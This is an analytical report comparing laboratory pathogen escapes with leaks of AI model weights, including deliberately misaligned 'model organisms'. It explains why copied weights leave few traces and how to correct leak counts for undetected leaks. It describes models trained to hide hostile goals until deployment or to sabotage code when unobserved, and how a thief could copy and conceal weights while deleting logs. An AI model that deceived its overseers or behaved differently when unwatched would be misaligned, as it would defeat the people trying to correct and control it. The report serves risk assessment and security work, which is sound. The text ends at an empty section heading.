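# Why copied AI models leave fewer traces than escaped pathogens, and how to correct leak counts for it

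## What counts as a leak, and how a leak becomes a number

Laboratories sometimes lose control of the dangerous things they study, and researchers try to count how often this happens. They have long done so in biology. According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, Sulkin and Pike gathered 4,079 reports of laboratory infections in studies that ran in the United States from 1935 to 1978. Researchers have hardly begun to count leaks in artificial intelligence (AI), where a laboratory can lose control of a file rather than a pathogen.

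A laboratory worker who catches the virus she works with may cough, take a test or infect her family, and any of these could alert someone to the leak. But when someone copies an AI model's files, the original stays in place and runs as before, and the copy can sit on a private machine for years. A short list of known AI leaks may therefore mean that few happened or that few were discovered, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

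### What can leak

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the model does its job. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) explains that a thief would want the weights because training a leading model takes enormous computing power (the reported cost for OpenAI's GPT-4 was $78 million), while running a stolen one takes only modest computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The owner's restrictions and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so one project can leave behind many files worth stealing.

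Some of these files hold models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a harmful trait, such as deception, in order to study it. These deliberately misaligned models are also called model organisms, by analogy with the mice that biologists study. A team at the AI company Anthropic made the early case for the method in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. In one experiment proposed there, researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, mark every input as either training or real use, and reward only helpful and harmless answers during training. They then switch the mark to "real use" and check whether the hostile goal comes back.

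Misaligned models are now usually made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned its models on examples of misaligned behaviour using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that sit on top of the original model. An adapter counts as weights here because anyone who also has the base model can use it to rebuild the misaligned one. Adapters are a tiny fraction of the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes. This matters for detection because RAND expected the large size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor.

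A leak is any event in which someone unauthorised gains control of a copy of restricted weights, whether through theft, carelessness or an insider. Each event counts once, so a thief who takes twenty checkpoints in one night has caused one leak. The biological counterpart is a laboratory-acquired infection, meaning one caught through laboratory work, whether or not it spreads further.

Weights that the owner publishes on purpose do not count as a leak, even if publishing them was unwise. RAND points out that once a model is public, there is no value in guarding particular copies of it. A model found circulating online is therefore evidence of a leak only if its owner never released it. Training a new model on another model's outputs does not count either. RAND includes such mimicry in its study alongside theft and copying, but the imitator produces a model with different weights that behaves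 somewhat like the original, without obtaining a copy of the original weights.

Unauthorised use is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* recounts how a contractor's employee and some colleagues got into a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its online location. They could use the model where it ran, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Nobody can shut out a person who holds the file, so this kind of episode is a security breach but not a leak as defined here.

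### Why anyone wants the number

Some people compare building misaligned models with gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new properties. The United States Government (2026), in a policy that prohibits federal funding for the most hazardous gain-of-function research, defines it as research that enhances a biological agent "in ways that make it more dangerous". *Model Organisms of Misalignment* concedes that its own programme similarly involves building models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. It answers that models of GPT-4's generation were too weak to do serious harm, that fine-tuning adds little capability, and that the risk stays narrow "so long as" nobody releases the models publicly. Opponents of the comparison add that many of these experiments involve a weak model outwitting a weak overseer, and that such a model threatens nobody wherever it runs.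 That seems right, but the defence is less convincing for attempts to train a dangerous capability into a model to see whether it can be done, which a reply under *Three types of model organism* likens to gain-of-function research. As the underlying models become more capable, the defence also depends more on the models staying where they are, and we need an escape rate to know how often they do.

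Biologists compute escape rates from known cases. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used four infections from US high-containment laboratories between 2004 and 2010, all undetected or unreported when they occurred. An average of 292 registered laboratories over seven years makes 2,044 laboratory-years, so the escape rate is 4/2,044, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100, or 18%.

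Estimates of pandemic risk rest on small lists of this kind. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) estimates a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that one laboratory-year of work on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. According to the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*, the virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data, factored in the special precautions in his own work, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. The two sides disagree enormously about what precautions achieve, but both start from infections that somebody found and reported, so any error in that list affects both estimates.

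### Five steps from event to count

A case has to pass five steps before it appears in a public count:

1. The event happens.
2. It leaves a trace.
3. Someone sees the trace.
4. Someone connects the trace to its source.
5. Someone records the case publicly.

An infection in Taiwan in 2021 passed all five. A research assistant at Academia Sinica, the country's top research institute, worked in a laboratory that used mice to study the Delta variant of the COVID-19 virus. *Taiwan investigates possible COVID lab leak as scientist tests positive* (Ellis, Chien and Matsuyama, 2021) reported that infected mice bit her in October and again in November, and that the health minister said she was exposed to the virus in mid-November. The trace emerged over about two weeks. According to Taiwan News, she had a slight cough on 26 November, a worse one on 4 December, and trouble with smell and taste on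 8 December. She got tested because of that last symptom, and the result came back positive on 9 December.

By then she had already left the job. The mouse bites were an earlier trace, but the institute's president told legislators that nobody had properly reported them (Taipei Times, 2021). The institute learned of the case that afternoon from the Central Epidemic Command Center, the government body in charge of the epidemic response, rather than discovering the escape itself (Academia Sinica, 2021).

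Investigators connected the infection to the laboratory in a few days, partly because they were lucky that Taiwan had so few cases. The Taipei Times reported that the virus from the patient and the virus in the laboratory had corresponding genomes, and that she was Taiwan's first domestic case in more than a month. According to Taiwan News, inspectors also found the virus on tables and doorknobs inside the laboratory but on nothing they tested outside it. In a city with thousands of Delta cases, a laboratory worker's cough would have attracted less interest, and a similar genome would have been weaker evidence that she was infected at work. *Biological Risks and Laboratory-Acquired Infections* describes this as a general difficulty, because the same microbe is sometimes present both in the workplace and in the population around it. Press conferences and a 28-page report from the institute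 soon put the case on the public record, and the Taipei Times covered the report's findings. Investigators could not at first say whether a bite or a contaminated surface had infected her, but this doesn't affect the count, because a case can be counted once its source is known, even if the mechanism isn't.

Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* that high-containment laboratories do not routinely test workers who feel well, so infections without symptoms can also go undetected. Even detected infections may not be published. Pike found that only 64% of the laboratory infections reported to him and his colleagues had appeared in print. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a later catalogue, says that none of the earlier lists it drew on is complete, partly because the underlying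 case studies depend on self-reporting.

Suppose a research group trains a model to behave well in tests and to sabotage code when it appears to be unobserved, and keeps the checkpoints on a shared computing cluster. A contractor with a valid account copies one of them to a private drive. The only trace may be one line in an access log, which looks like any colleague's download. Someone would have to read that line and find it odd before the system deletes the log. Nobody has much reason to look, because nothing is missing and the group's experiments still work.

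If the contractor keeps the copy offline, the leak will probably leave no further evidence. If he runs it behind an anonymous online service a year later, a customer might complain that the service writes broken code. The broken code is a new trace of the leak, but she will most likely conclude that the model is bad. To identify the leak, she would have to suspect that the service was running a stolen research model and then compare it with the original, which only the research group has. Even if the group recognises its own work, the laboratory still has to decide whether to tell anyone.

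Companies sometimes disclose digital intrusions publicly. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Fireworks AI, which runs AI systems for other businesses, found one breach on 6 October 2026, suffered another later that month, hired outside investigators and published an updated account in November. But Fireworks had affected customers to notify, and a laboratory that loses a copy of its own research model may have none. Public notices can also be too vague to use in a count. Greig lists "datasets and other AI-related data" among the things the intruders reached, and someone keeping a list of leaked weights could not tell from that phrase whether to add an entry.

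### Exposure, rate and detection probability

A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the amount of activity in which a leak could have happened. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, and whether nine is many depends on how much laboratory work Canadians did in those years. Statisticians call this amount of activity the exposure. Biosafety papers use the same word for a person's contact with a pathogen, but here it means the amount of activity, measured in laboratory-years. One laboratory working for one year contributes one laboratory-year.

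A leak rate depends on the events counted and the number they are divided by. Klotz and Sylvester had to divide by laboratories of every safety level, although their four infections came from a single level, and they point out that this made their rate too low. The choice of event matters even more. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites US figures for the same seven years that include 639 reports of releases, 11 of them involving laboratory-acquired infections. Over 2,044 laboratory-years, the 4 infections that went undetected or unreported give a rate of 0.2% a year, all 11 give 0.5%, and the 639 reports give 31%. The denominator is harder to establish for AI, because a laboratory with one misaligned model and a laboratory with hundreds both contribute one laboratory-year, and researchers can make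 such models without registering anywhere, whereas US pathogen laboratories must register.

The true rate, λ (lambda), is the average number of leaks per laboratory-year, including those that nobody ever finds. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a leak ends up in the count being used. Over an exposure of E laboratory-years, we should expect λ × E leaks, of which λ × p × E reach the count. Dividing the count by the exposure therefore gives an estimate of λ × p, which equals the true rate only if the count includes every leak.

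The probability p that a leak is counted is the product of the chances of four steps, each given the ones before it: the leak leaves a trace, someone sees the trace, someone connects it to the leak, and someone records the leak. If each step had an 80% chance, to use an invented number, p would be 41%. If only one leak in twenty gets past one of the steps, p cannot exceed 5%, however likely the other steps are. The value of p also depends on the list. It will usually be higher for a laboratory's private incident log than for a list that an outsider compiles from news reports, because the log does not depend on publication.

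For pathogens, there is at least some evidence about p. Klotz and Sylvester quote a simulation by Merler and colleagues in which an escape of pandemic influenza had a 5–15% chance of going undetected. That would put p between 85% and 95% if people traced and published every escape they detected, but Pike's 64% suggests that they do not. For model weights, RAND knew in 2024 of one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two". The true number was about that if p is close to 1, but it could have been many times higher if p is small.

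## How an escaped pathogen shows itself, and when it does not

A single infected laboratory worker may never see a doctor, or may see one who mistakes her illness for a cold. If she infects two people and each of them infects two more, seven people have caught the pathogen, and a doctor who misses it in the first six can still recognise it in the seventh. The chance that someone sees the trace, one of the four chances that make up p, therefore rises as the pathogen spreads.

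### How infections add up to a signal

Epidemiologists describe the spread with a branching model, in which each case infects some number of other people, who may infect others in turn. R is the average number of people a case infects. The actual number varies, and the simplest version of the model assumes that it follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent chance events produce. At R = 2, a case then has a 14% chance of infecting nobody, so even a pathogen that could cause an epidemic may get no further than the first person.

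We can also work out the chance, q, that a whole chain of infections dies out. This happens if every person whom the first case infects starts a chain that dies out too. If she infects n people, the chance of that is q^n, and averaging q^n over the Poisson distribution gives:

q = exp(R(q − 1))

When R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so every chain eventually stops. When R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the chance that a chain dies out on its own. At R = 2 this chance is about 0.20, so about one escape in five would die out, and the other four would keep growing until people intervened or the pathogen ran out of people to infect.

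Real infections spread less evenly than this. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* replaces the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial one, whose extra parameter, k, describes how much infectiousness varies between cases. A small k means a few people cause most of the infections while most people infect nobody. If R stays at 2 but k is 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), the chance that a chain dies out rises from 20% to 81%.

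Suppose that doctors diagnose each case with chance a, independently of the others. They miss every case in a chain of m cases with chance (1 − a)^m, so they notice the chain with chance 1 − (1 − a)^m. *Assessing the danger of self-sustained HIV epidemics in heterosexuals* makes the same assumption about HIV, treating the number of observed cases in a chain as a binomial draw from the true number. If a = 0.1, the chance of noticing is 10% for one case, 19% for two, 65% for ten and over 99% for fifty. At R = 2, a chain that grows at the average pace reaches 31 cases after four rounds of transmission, which gives a 96% chance of noticing it.

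Together, the two parts give the chance, u, that an escape never produces a diagnosis. The first case and everyone in the chains she starts must go undiagnosed, so u = (1 − a) × exp(R(u − 1)) in the Poisson version. The table shows results for a = 0.1. All inputs are illustrative.

| Pathogen | Chance that the chain dies out unaided | Chance of no diagnosis in the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Does not spread between people (R = 0) | 100% | 90% |
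| Spreads weakly (R = 0.5) | 100% | 82% |
| Spreads well and evenly (R = 2) | 20% | 17% |
| Spreads well but unevenly (R = 2, k = 0.2) | 81% | 67% |

Doctors are equally good at recognising a case in all four rows, yet the share of escapes they miss ranges from 17% to 90%. A list of known escapes will therefore over-represent contagious pathogens. *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* derives the probability of each chain size, and chains are small for weakly spreading pathogens. At R = 0.5, in the Poisson version, 61% of chains consist of the first case alone.

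The missed escapes are also mostly the ones that did little harm, because a chain of infection has to stop early to stay unnoticed. They still belong in an escape rate, since the laboratory lost control of the pathogen whether or not the infected worker happened to stay at home that week.

Klotz and Sylvester quoted a 5–15% chance that an escape of pandemic influenza goes undetected. That figure comes from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which uses a far more detailed model that simulates individual laboratory workers and their contacts. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) says the result depends on how readily the virus spreads and how often it causes symptoms. The 17% in the table is close to the simulated range, which is some reassurance about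 the simple formula. But the simulation describes a virus that spreads well, so its figure is not suitable for a pathogen that rarely passes between people.

The formula also assumes that each new case gives doctors an independent chance to detect the disease. It overestimates the chance of detection if they all miss the disease for the same reason, such as having no test for it. After a first diagnosis, later cases become easier to find because investigators look for them, so an outbreak with fifty documented cases may have been discovered through one lucky test. *Using Routine Surveillance Data* models this situation separately, and uses only the first detected case from each cluster so that the extra searching doesn't bias the estimate.

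### Connecting an outbreak to a laboratory

Doctors can notice an outbreak without anyone suspecting a laboratory, and the person they diagnose may never have been near one. When R is below 1, a chain contains 1/(1 − R) cases on average, and only one of them caught the pathogen from the original source. At R = 0.5, half of the infected people caught it from someone else, and at R = 0.8, four in five did. *Using Routine Surveillance Data* applies this arithmetic to infections that people catch from animals, but it also holds when the source is a laboratory.

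Investigators can trace an outbreak backwards by asking patients whom they met. *Assessing the danger of self-sustained HIV epidemics in heterosexuals* points out that missing even one person can make a single chain of infection look like two. The part without the laboratory worker then appears to have no source. Comparing genomes is more reliable, because related infections still look related when the person who linked them is missing.

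Investigators can also use a virus's genome to estimate roughly how far along a chain of infections it is. *Estimating Re and overdispersion in secondary cases* models a mutation in one person as passing to everyone further down the chain, which divides the chain into clusters of patients with identical genomes. A patient whose virus exactly matches a laboratory's stock is therefore likely to be near the start of the chain. To make the comparison, investigators need to know which laboratory to ask and have a sample of its stock.

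The influenza virus that spread in 1977 belonged to a type, H1N1, that had disappeared from people two decades earlier, and its genes closely resembled those of strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they circulate, so if this one had been passing unnoticed from person to person since 1950, its genes should have been quite different by 1977. Something had preserved the virus, most likely a laboratory freezer.

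No one can tell from the genome whose freezer the virus came from or how it got out. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues report the hypothesis that a vaccine trial used live virus that its makers had not weakened properly. They then call the epidemic the only documented one to result directly from research, which seems too strong for something they have just described as a hypothesis. Someone compiling a list of escapes would have to decide whether to include an event that caused a worldwide epidemic but has no known laboratory, date or first case.

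A more distinctive strain can narrow the search. In 2002 and 2003, researchers in India found MEF-1, a laboratory reference strain of poliovirus, in children with polio. Its presence in patients was itself evidence of an escape. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists the episode with a vaccine facility as the source and eight or ten cases, but gives no cause.

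### What the largest recent list leaves out

The review by Blacksell and colleagues is the most comprehensive of its kind, and later writers often use its totals. The team searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and three online collections of biosafety and outbreak reports for material in English, Chinese and German from January 2000 to September 2021. They found 164 reports, and the 94 that met their criteria describe 309 laboratory-acquired infections with 51 pathogens. The review also lists 16 escapes of pathogens from containment.

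This report counts each leak event once, so the 309 infections represent fewer than 309 leaks. A single outbreak of *Salmonella* among students and staff in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounts for 109 of the infections. Those 109 include some children who lived with the people infected at work, because the original investigation did not count them separately.

The number of infections found also depends on the kind of source. Journal articles made up 85 of the 94 reports but described only 143 infections, while nine online reports described the other 166. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues criticise the review for relying partly on news reports and blog posts, which may be unreliable. Their concern is reasonable, but accepting only journal articles would have excluded more than half of the infections.

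The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, or 77%. Without the big *Salmonella* outbreak, it accounts for 129 of 200, or 65%. Africa and South America have five infections each. The United States has many laboratories, and people there also report more of what goes wrong, so its high count doesn't show that American laboratories are unusually dangerous.

Ross and Harper (2023) explain part of the imbalance in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a policy paper for the London institute Chatham House. Most countries do not require laboratories to document or report accidental breaches. Even where laboratories must record accidents, the records often never reach a national authority. The detection probability p therefore differs from country to country. Dividing the 309 infections by the world's laboratory-years mixes countries where many infections reach the list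 with countries where hardly any do, and the resulting rate will be too low for both.

Blacksell and colleagues also excluded reports without enough detail, reports of people who came into contact with a pathogen but did not catch it, and serological surveillance of staff. Serological surveillance tests workers' blood for antibodies, which show past infection even in someone who never felt ill. Leaving it out is understandable, since the review was mainly meant to find what causes laboratory infections, and an antibody test rarely shows which mistake was responsible. But this removes the infections that doctors are least likely to find by other means, so readers can learn very little from the list about how many workers get infected without symptoms. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their data could be only "the tip of the iceberg", with a bias towards severe cases.

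Sulkin and Pike's older list records 4,079 infections from 1930 to 1978, or about 83 a year, compared with about 14 a year in the new review. Ross and Harper caution against reading this as a trend, partly because the earlier researchers also asked laboratory staff about unpublished infections. If only 64% of the older infections had appeared in print, as Pike found, published cases alone would have come to roughly 53 a year. The change of method therefore explains some of the drop. Safer laboratories or a growing reluctance to publish could explain the remaining difference between 53 and 14.

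The 16 escapes are also a mixed group. Four stayed inside the laboratory's outer barrier, and the review records no infections in six, so someone must have discovered those six by means other than illness. Anyone counting only pathogens that reached people outside would have to go through the list and remove the others one by one.

### Infections without symptoms

Testing a whole workforce shows more directly which infections doctors miss. *Lymphocytic Choriomeningitis Virus in Employees and Mice at Multipremises Feeder-Rodent Operation* describes a 2012 outbreak at an American business that bred rodents as animal feed. The virus lives in mice and can cause meningitis in people. Investigators tested the blood of all 52 employees at one site and found antibodies indicating recent infection in 13. Nine of the 13 remembered being ill, five had sought medical treatment, and doctors had diagnosed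 meningitis in four.

If we count only the four diagnoses, a was about 31%, and the blood tests found roughly three times as many infections as the doctors had. The illnesses were easy to overlook because the most common symptoms, headache, nausea and fever, have many possible causes. The noticing formula gives a 99% chance of at least one diagnosis with 13 people infected, but only 31% if the virus had infected a single employee.

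Tuberculosis is harder to spot. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) reports on 13 previously unpublished investigations of tuberculosis infections in American laboratories. Skin tests showed that 72 of the 275 exposed workers (26%) had recently become infected. Without treatment, only about 10% of such people develop active disease, so we should expect about seven of the 72 to have fallen ill. An average outbreak infected five or six people. At that rate (a = 0.1), the chance that at least one of them would ever become ill is 41% for five people and 47% for six, so waiting for symptoms would have missed more than half of the outbreaks of this size.

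These figures do not transfer neatly to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. The rodent breeder was not a laboratory, and its staff had less reason than a virologist to connect a fever with their work. Tuberculosis stays dormant unusually often. The 13 tuberculosis investigations also took place because somebody already suspected a problem, so we cannot tell from them how many outbreaks nobody suspected. The two examples do show that a can be as low as 10% for one pathogen and three times that for another, which is a good reason not to apply a single correction factor to a list of 51 pathogens.

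Blood tests can also reveal an infection when nobody remembers an accident. The National Research Council describes two workers at plants producing large quantities of HIV who became infected. One had an injury involving a concentrated preparation. The other had no known accident and no risk factor outside work, so the accident log would not have revealed the infection. Cohen and colleagues model routine screening of workers who handle potential pandemic pathogens. In the formula, screening raises the chance of diagnosing the first case, when no growing chain of infections gives doctors another opportunity.

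### Strains that already circulate

Even when an infection is obvious, its laboratory origin can go unnoticed if the disease is also common outside. Suppose a worker has a 10% chance each year of catching influenza in the community and a 0.1% chance of catching it in the laboratory. Only about one in a hundred influenza infections among such workers would then come from the laboratory, and a doctor would have no reason to ask about the laboratory. Sequencing the virus would help if the laboratory's strain differed from those going around that winter, but it might not settle the question if the laboratory had recently collected its samples from local patients.

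When investigators can't trace individual cases, they can sometimes compare rates. The National Research Council cites a study from Utah in which hepatitis B was 14 times as common among clinical laboratory workers as in the general population. If the two groups faced the same risks outside work, about 13 of every 14 infections among the workers came from the laboratory. This method works only when the excess is large. It would miss the laboratory's contribution in the influenza illustration, which adds 1% to a rate that varies far more than that from year to year.

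### An escape recognised slowly

The largest escape on Blacksell and colleagues' list happened in Lanzhou, in north-western China, in mid-2019. A factory making a vaccine against *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis, used expired disinfectant. As Ross and Harper explain, live bacteria then left the building in its waste gas. The outbreak reached 10,528 infections. Blacksell and colleagues include it among their 16 escapes but leave its infections out of their total of 309.

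In Lanzhou the bacteria reached thousands of people directly through the air. Brucellosis seldom passes from one person to another, so the branching model would have predicted a short chain and a good chance that nobody noticed. The noticing formula still applies if m is the total number of people infected instead of the length of a chain. With m above 10,000, discovery is practically certain even if doctors recognise only one case in a hundred.

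The formula leaves out how long discovery takes. The two reports that Blacksell and colleagues cite for the course of the outbreak date from September and November 2020, more than a year after the release. The first is a bulletin from the city's health commission about people with *Brucella* antibodies. The second, from Reuters, put the number of positive tests at over 6,000, so thousands of infections were counted late. Early brucellosis resembles many other feverish illnesses, and officials found much of the outbreak only by testing people's blood. A list of escapes compiled at the end of 2019 would have badly underestimated this one.

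Lanzhou also shows why it matters whether we count infections or incidents. In Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues' review of 1974 to 2024, China has 89% of the infections, almost all from this one factory, but only 4% of the incidents. The United States has 4% of the infections and 37.5% of the incidents.

### Concealment and forgotten stocks

Sometimes people know about an escape and hide it. Ross and Harper describe workers who keep quiet because they fear reprisals, and managers and governments who worry about embarrassment, outside scrutiny and diplomatic trouble. A bigger outbreak is harder to hide, but a determined government can still give a false account of its origin, as Soviet officials did when they blamed contaminated meat for the anthrax that escaped from a military facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979. An outbreak's growth does little to help in these cases, because someone has already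 detected the escape.

SARS tends to make people ill enough to need a doctor, and the laboratory escapes of 2003–2004 came to light through sick workers. But a pathogen that infects nobody, however dangerous it is, produces no patients to reveal the escape.

In July 2014, staff moving laboratories on the US National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found old vials of the smallpox virus in cold storage. Blacksell and colleagues count this as an escape within the laboratory, caused by a procedural error, with no infections. They blame weak inventories and a failure to pass on knowledge when staff changed. Nobody had been looking for the vials, and staff found them only because they had to pack for the move. If someone had taken a vial a few years earlier and kept it frozen, there would have been no illness to investigate, and an inventory check would not have shown that anything was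 missing.

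## Why a copied file gives no such signal

If the smallpox vials had been on an inventory and someone had stolen one, the next check would have found one missing. Even a perfect inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a file, because the original is still there. A leak can therefore go uncounted because it fails the second of the five steps from event to count, where an event has to leave a trace.

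### What happens to the copy

Running the copied model leaves traces too, but mostly on machines that the thief controls. A contagious pathogen spreads among people who see doctors, colleagues and relatives. Weights need only a computer, and whoever runs them can keep everyone else away from it. The third step therefore fails, because nobody who would report the trace can see it. Someone with their own copy of a model also doesn't need to be as cautious as the outsiders who got into Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Tom's Hardware, those outsiders gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut them off.

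A thief does have to keep the machine that holds a stolen model closed to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them from people looking for models to use or trying stolen access keys. A stolen model left reachable would probably attract visitors too, but many of them would be criminals after free computing power, who have little reason to ask where the model came from and even less to report it.

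A copied model also makes nobody ill. An infected worker who feels sick wants to know why and can ask a doctor to find out. The victims of a stolen model, like the customer in the earlier example who received broken code, may never suspect that one was involved, so the fourth step, connecting the trace to its source, can fail.

Investigators can study the effects of secret software for years without learning whose it is. According to Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020), Symantec had tracked a hacking group since 2011 but could connect it to the CIA only after the agency's files leaked in 2017. Symantec was watching the tools' owner rather than a thief, but a thief's victims would face the same difficulty. Tracing use is also difficult with models that developers publish on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that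 openness makes it harder to control how people modify and use a model, and a summary of the 2026 edition by the International Institute for Sustainable Development adds that misuse of such models is harder to trace. With a secretly stolen model, investigators may not even know that anyone outside the laboratory has it.

As a pathogen spreads, the people it infects keep seeing doctors, but a file can be copied repeatedly without anyone in a similar role seeing it. Each holder chooses who gets the next copy and can choose people with as much to hide. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance (an invented number) of giving the leak away. The noticing formula then gives a 5% chance of discovering the leak from fifty copies, compared with over 99% for the fifty infections in the earlier illustration. Even 5% may be too high, because the formula treats the copies as independent, which fifty copies on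 one person's drives are not. The third step therefore fails again.

Exact copying also makes the fourth step harder. A virus mutates as it spreads, but a file can be copied any number of times without changing, so an investigator who finds a copy can't tell from its contents whether it came straight from the thief or from the tenth person to receive it.

Finally, a copied file does not decay, so it can sit on a drive for five years and still work as it did on the first day. Most infections run their course, after which doctors have fewer chances to diagnose them. Pathogens can also be stored for a long time, as the influenza virus of 1977 probably was, but only in a freezer that somebody keeps running. A long wait postpones the third step, and the leak goes uncounted in the meantime. It also makes the fourth step harder, because by the time the copy surfaces, the owner may have deleted the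 access logs and the people who worked on the model may have left.

### The Vault 7 theft

In 2016 a CIA employee copied a large part of the agency's collection of hacking tools. Like model weights, these tools were restricted files that someone could copy without disturbing the originals. WikiLeaks later published some of the material under the name Vault 7.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes the events as prosecutors presented them at trial. Schulte wrote software at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the CIA that built the tools, and for a time helped administer its servers. In March 2016, after disputes with another developer, the center moved him to a different branch. In April he used his administrator privileges to restore his control of a project he had lost in the move. The center noticed,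 warned him and ordered developers to hand over their administrator privileges to another division.

The CIA did not notice that Schulte still had access. On 20 April 2016, after the other developers had gone home, he copied the Center for Cyber Intelligence's entire tool-development archive from the backups, restored the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. By 5 May he had sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer. WikiLeaks began publishing them on 7 March 2017 and made 26 releases by November.

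The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It estimates that the employee took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The agency did not know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it, almost eleven months after the copying. If a hostile state had received the files and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computers that individual units run for their own work. The CIA therefore had no good way of knowing whether other thefts had already happened.

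Reuters' *U.S. Intel and Law Enforcement Agencies Were Aware of CIA Breach* (2017), published the day after the first release, contradicts the task force on when the agency found out. It reports that unnamed American officials said they had known of the breach since the end of 2016. If they were right, something other than publication revealed the theft, which weakens the claim that a thief who published nothing might have escaped notice. The task force's account seems more reliable than anonymous remarks made within a day of the news, because the task force had seven months to investigate and was admitting something embarrassing. Even if the officials were right, the theft went unnoticed for about eight months.

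The gap between theft and discovery can also put a leak in the wrong year. Salon dates the loss to March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing. Someone compiling leaks from press reports could easily repeat the error.

The task force's report is dated 17 October 2017, but the public did not learn of its findings until June 2020. The Washington Times (2020) covered the release on 16 June. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* explains that Sen. Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Department of Justice after it became evidence in a court case about the stolen tools. WikiLeaks had already made the leak public, but without a prosecution, outsiders might never have seen the agency's own account of how late it found out.

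### Why the CIA could not say what it had lost

The task force's upper estimate is about 190 times its lower one. The files had been on a software development network where the CIA did not require monitoring of what each user did. The network's servers also lacked what the task force called a "robust server audit capability", meaning a dependable record of activity on the servers. Good records of both kinds would have let the agency look up which files someone copied and when. The task force didn't have them, and admitted that it was making "educated assumptions" about the scope and timing of the loss.

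Developers also shared administrator passwords, so even a complete log might have shown which account was used but not who was using it. The network had no effective controls on removable drives, and users could reach old data indefinitely, so investigators could not rule out that much of its data had been copied. Even so, the network had passed the agency's certification and met all of its security requirements at the time.

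The task force therefore had to work partly from what WikiLeaks chose to publish. The releases contained material from two parts of the network, a source code store and a platform where developers shared documents, and the task force concluded that WikiLeaks had everything in both. If the recipient had published nothing, the task force would not have had even this evidence. When Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Schulte in 2024, he said, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage", Newsday reported.

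### Copying can leave traces

Copying can leave traces, as it did in the Vault 7 theft. According to the trial transcript of *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, a government witness who had examined the computers found that someone had opened two backup files from 3 March 2016 on the evening of 20 April. They belonged to the only backup in their folder whose last-accessed date did not match its creation and last-modified dates. Investigators also recovered fragments of the logs that Schulte had deleted, some of them from his own work computer. The task force's published pages date the theft only to spring 2016, whereas the witness could give the times to the minute.

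So the theft got past the second step and stalled at the third. A backup file had an odd date for almost eleven months, and nobody had any reason to look at it. A fever makes a patient feel unwell even if nobody is looking for an infection, but a line in a log only matters if a person or a program checks it. This kind of trace is also easy to lose. A last-accessed date normally records only the latest access, so if someone had opened the same backup for a routine repair that summer, they might have accidentally erased the evidence.

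The center also had an earlier warning, because it had caught Schulte restoring his own powers only days before. The CIA's task force says one of the agency's failures was not acting in a coordinated way on signs that someone with access to secrets posed a risk. It partly blames poor communication between the security, medical and line management offices, which sometimes kept them from putting the signs together. The mouse bites in the Taiwanese laboratory were a similar early trace. In both cases, people could have acted before they knew that anything had escaped.

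If a system records copying and someone reviews the records promptly, the owner can learn of a theft within hours, long before the copy surfaces and possibly sooner than an infected worker would show symptoms. The task force thought that monitoring and auditing could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. Its report is therefore good evidence about systems without monitoring but much weaker evidence about copying in general.

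### Size as an obstacle and a clue

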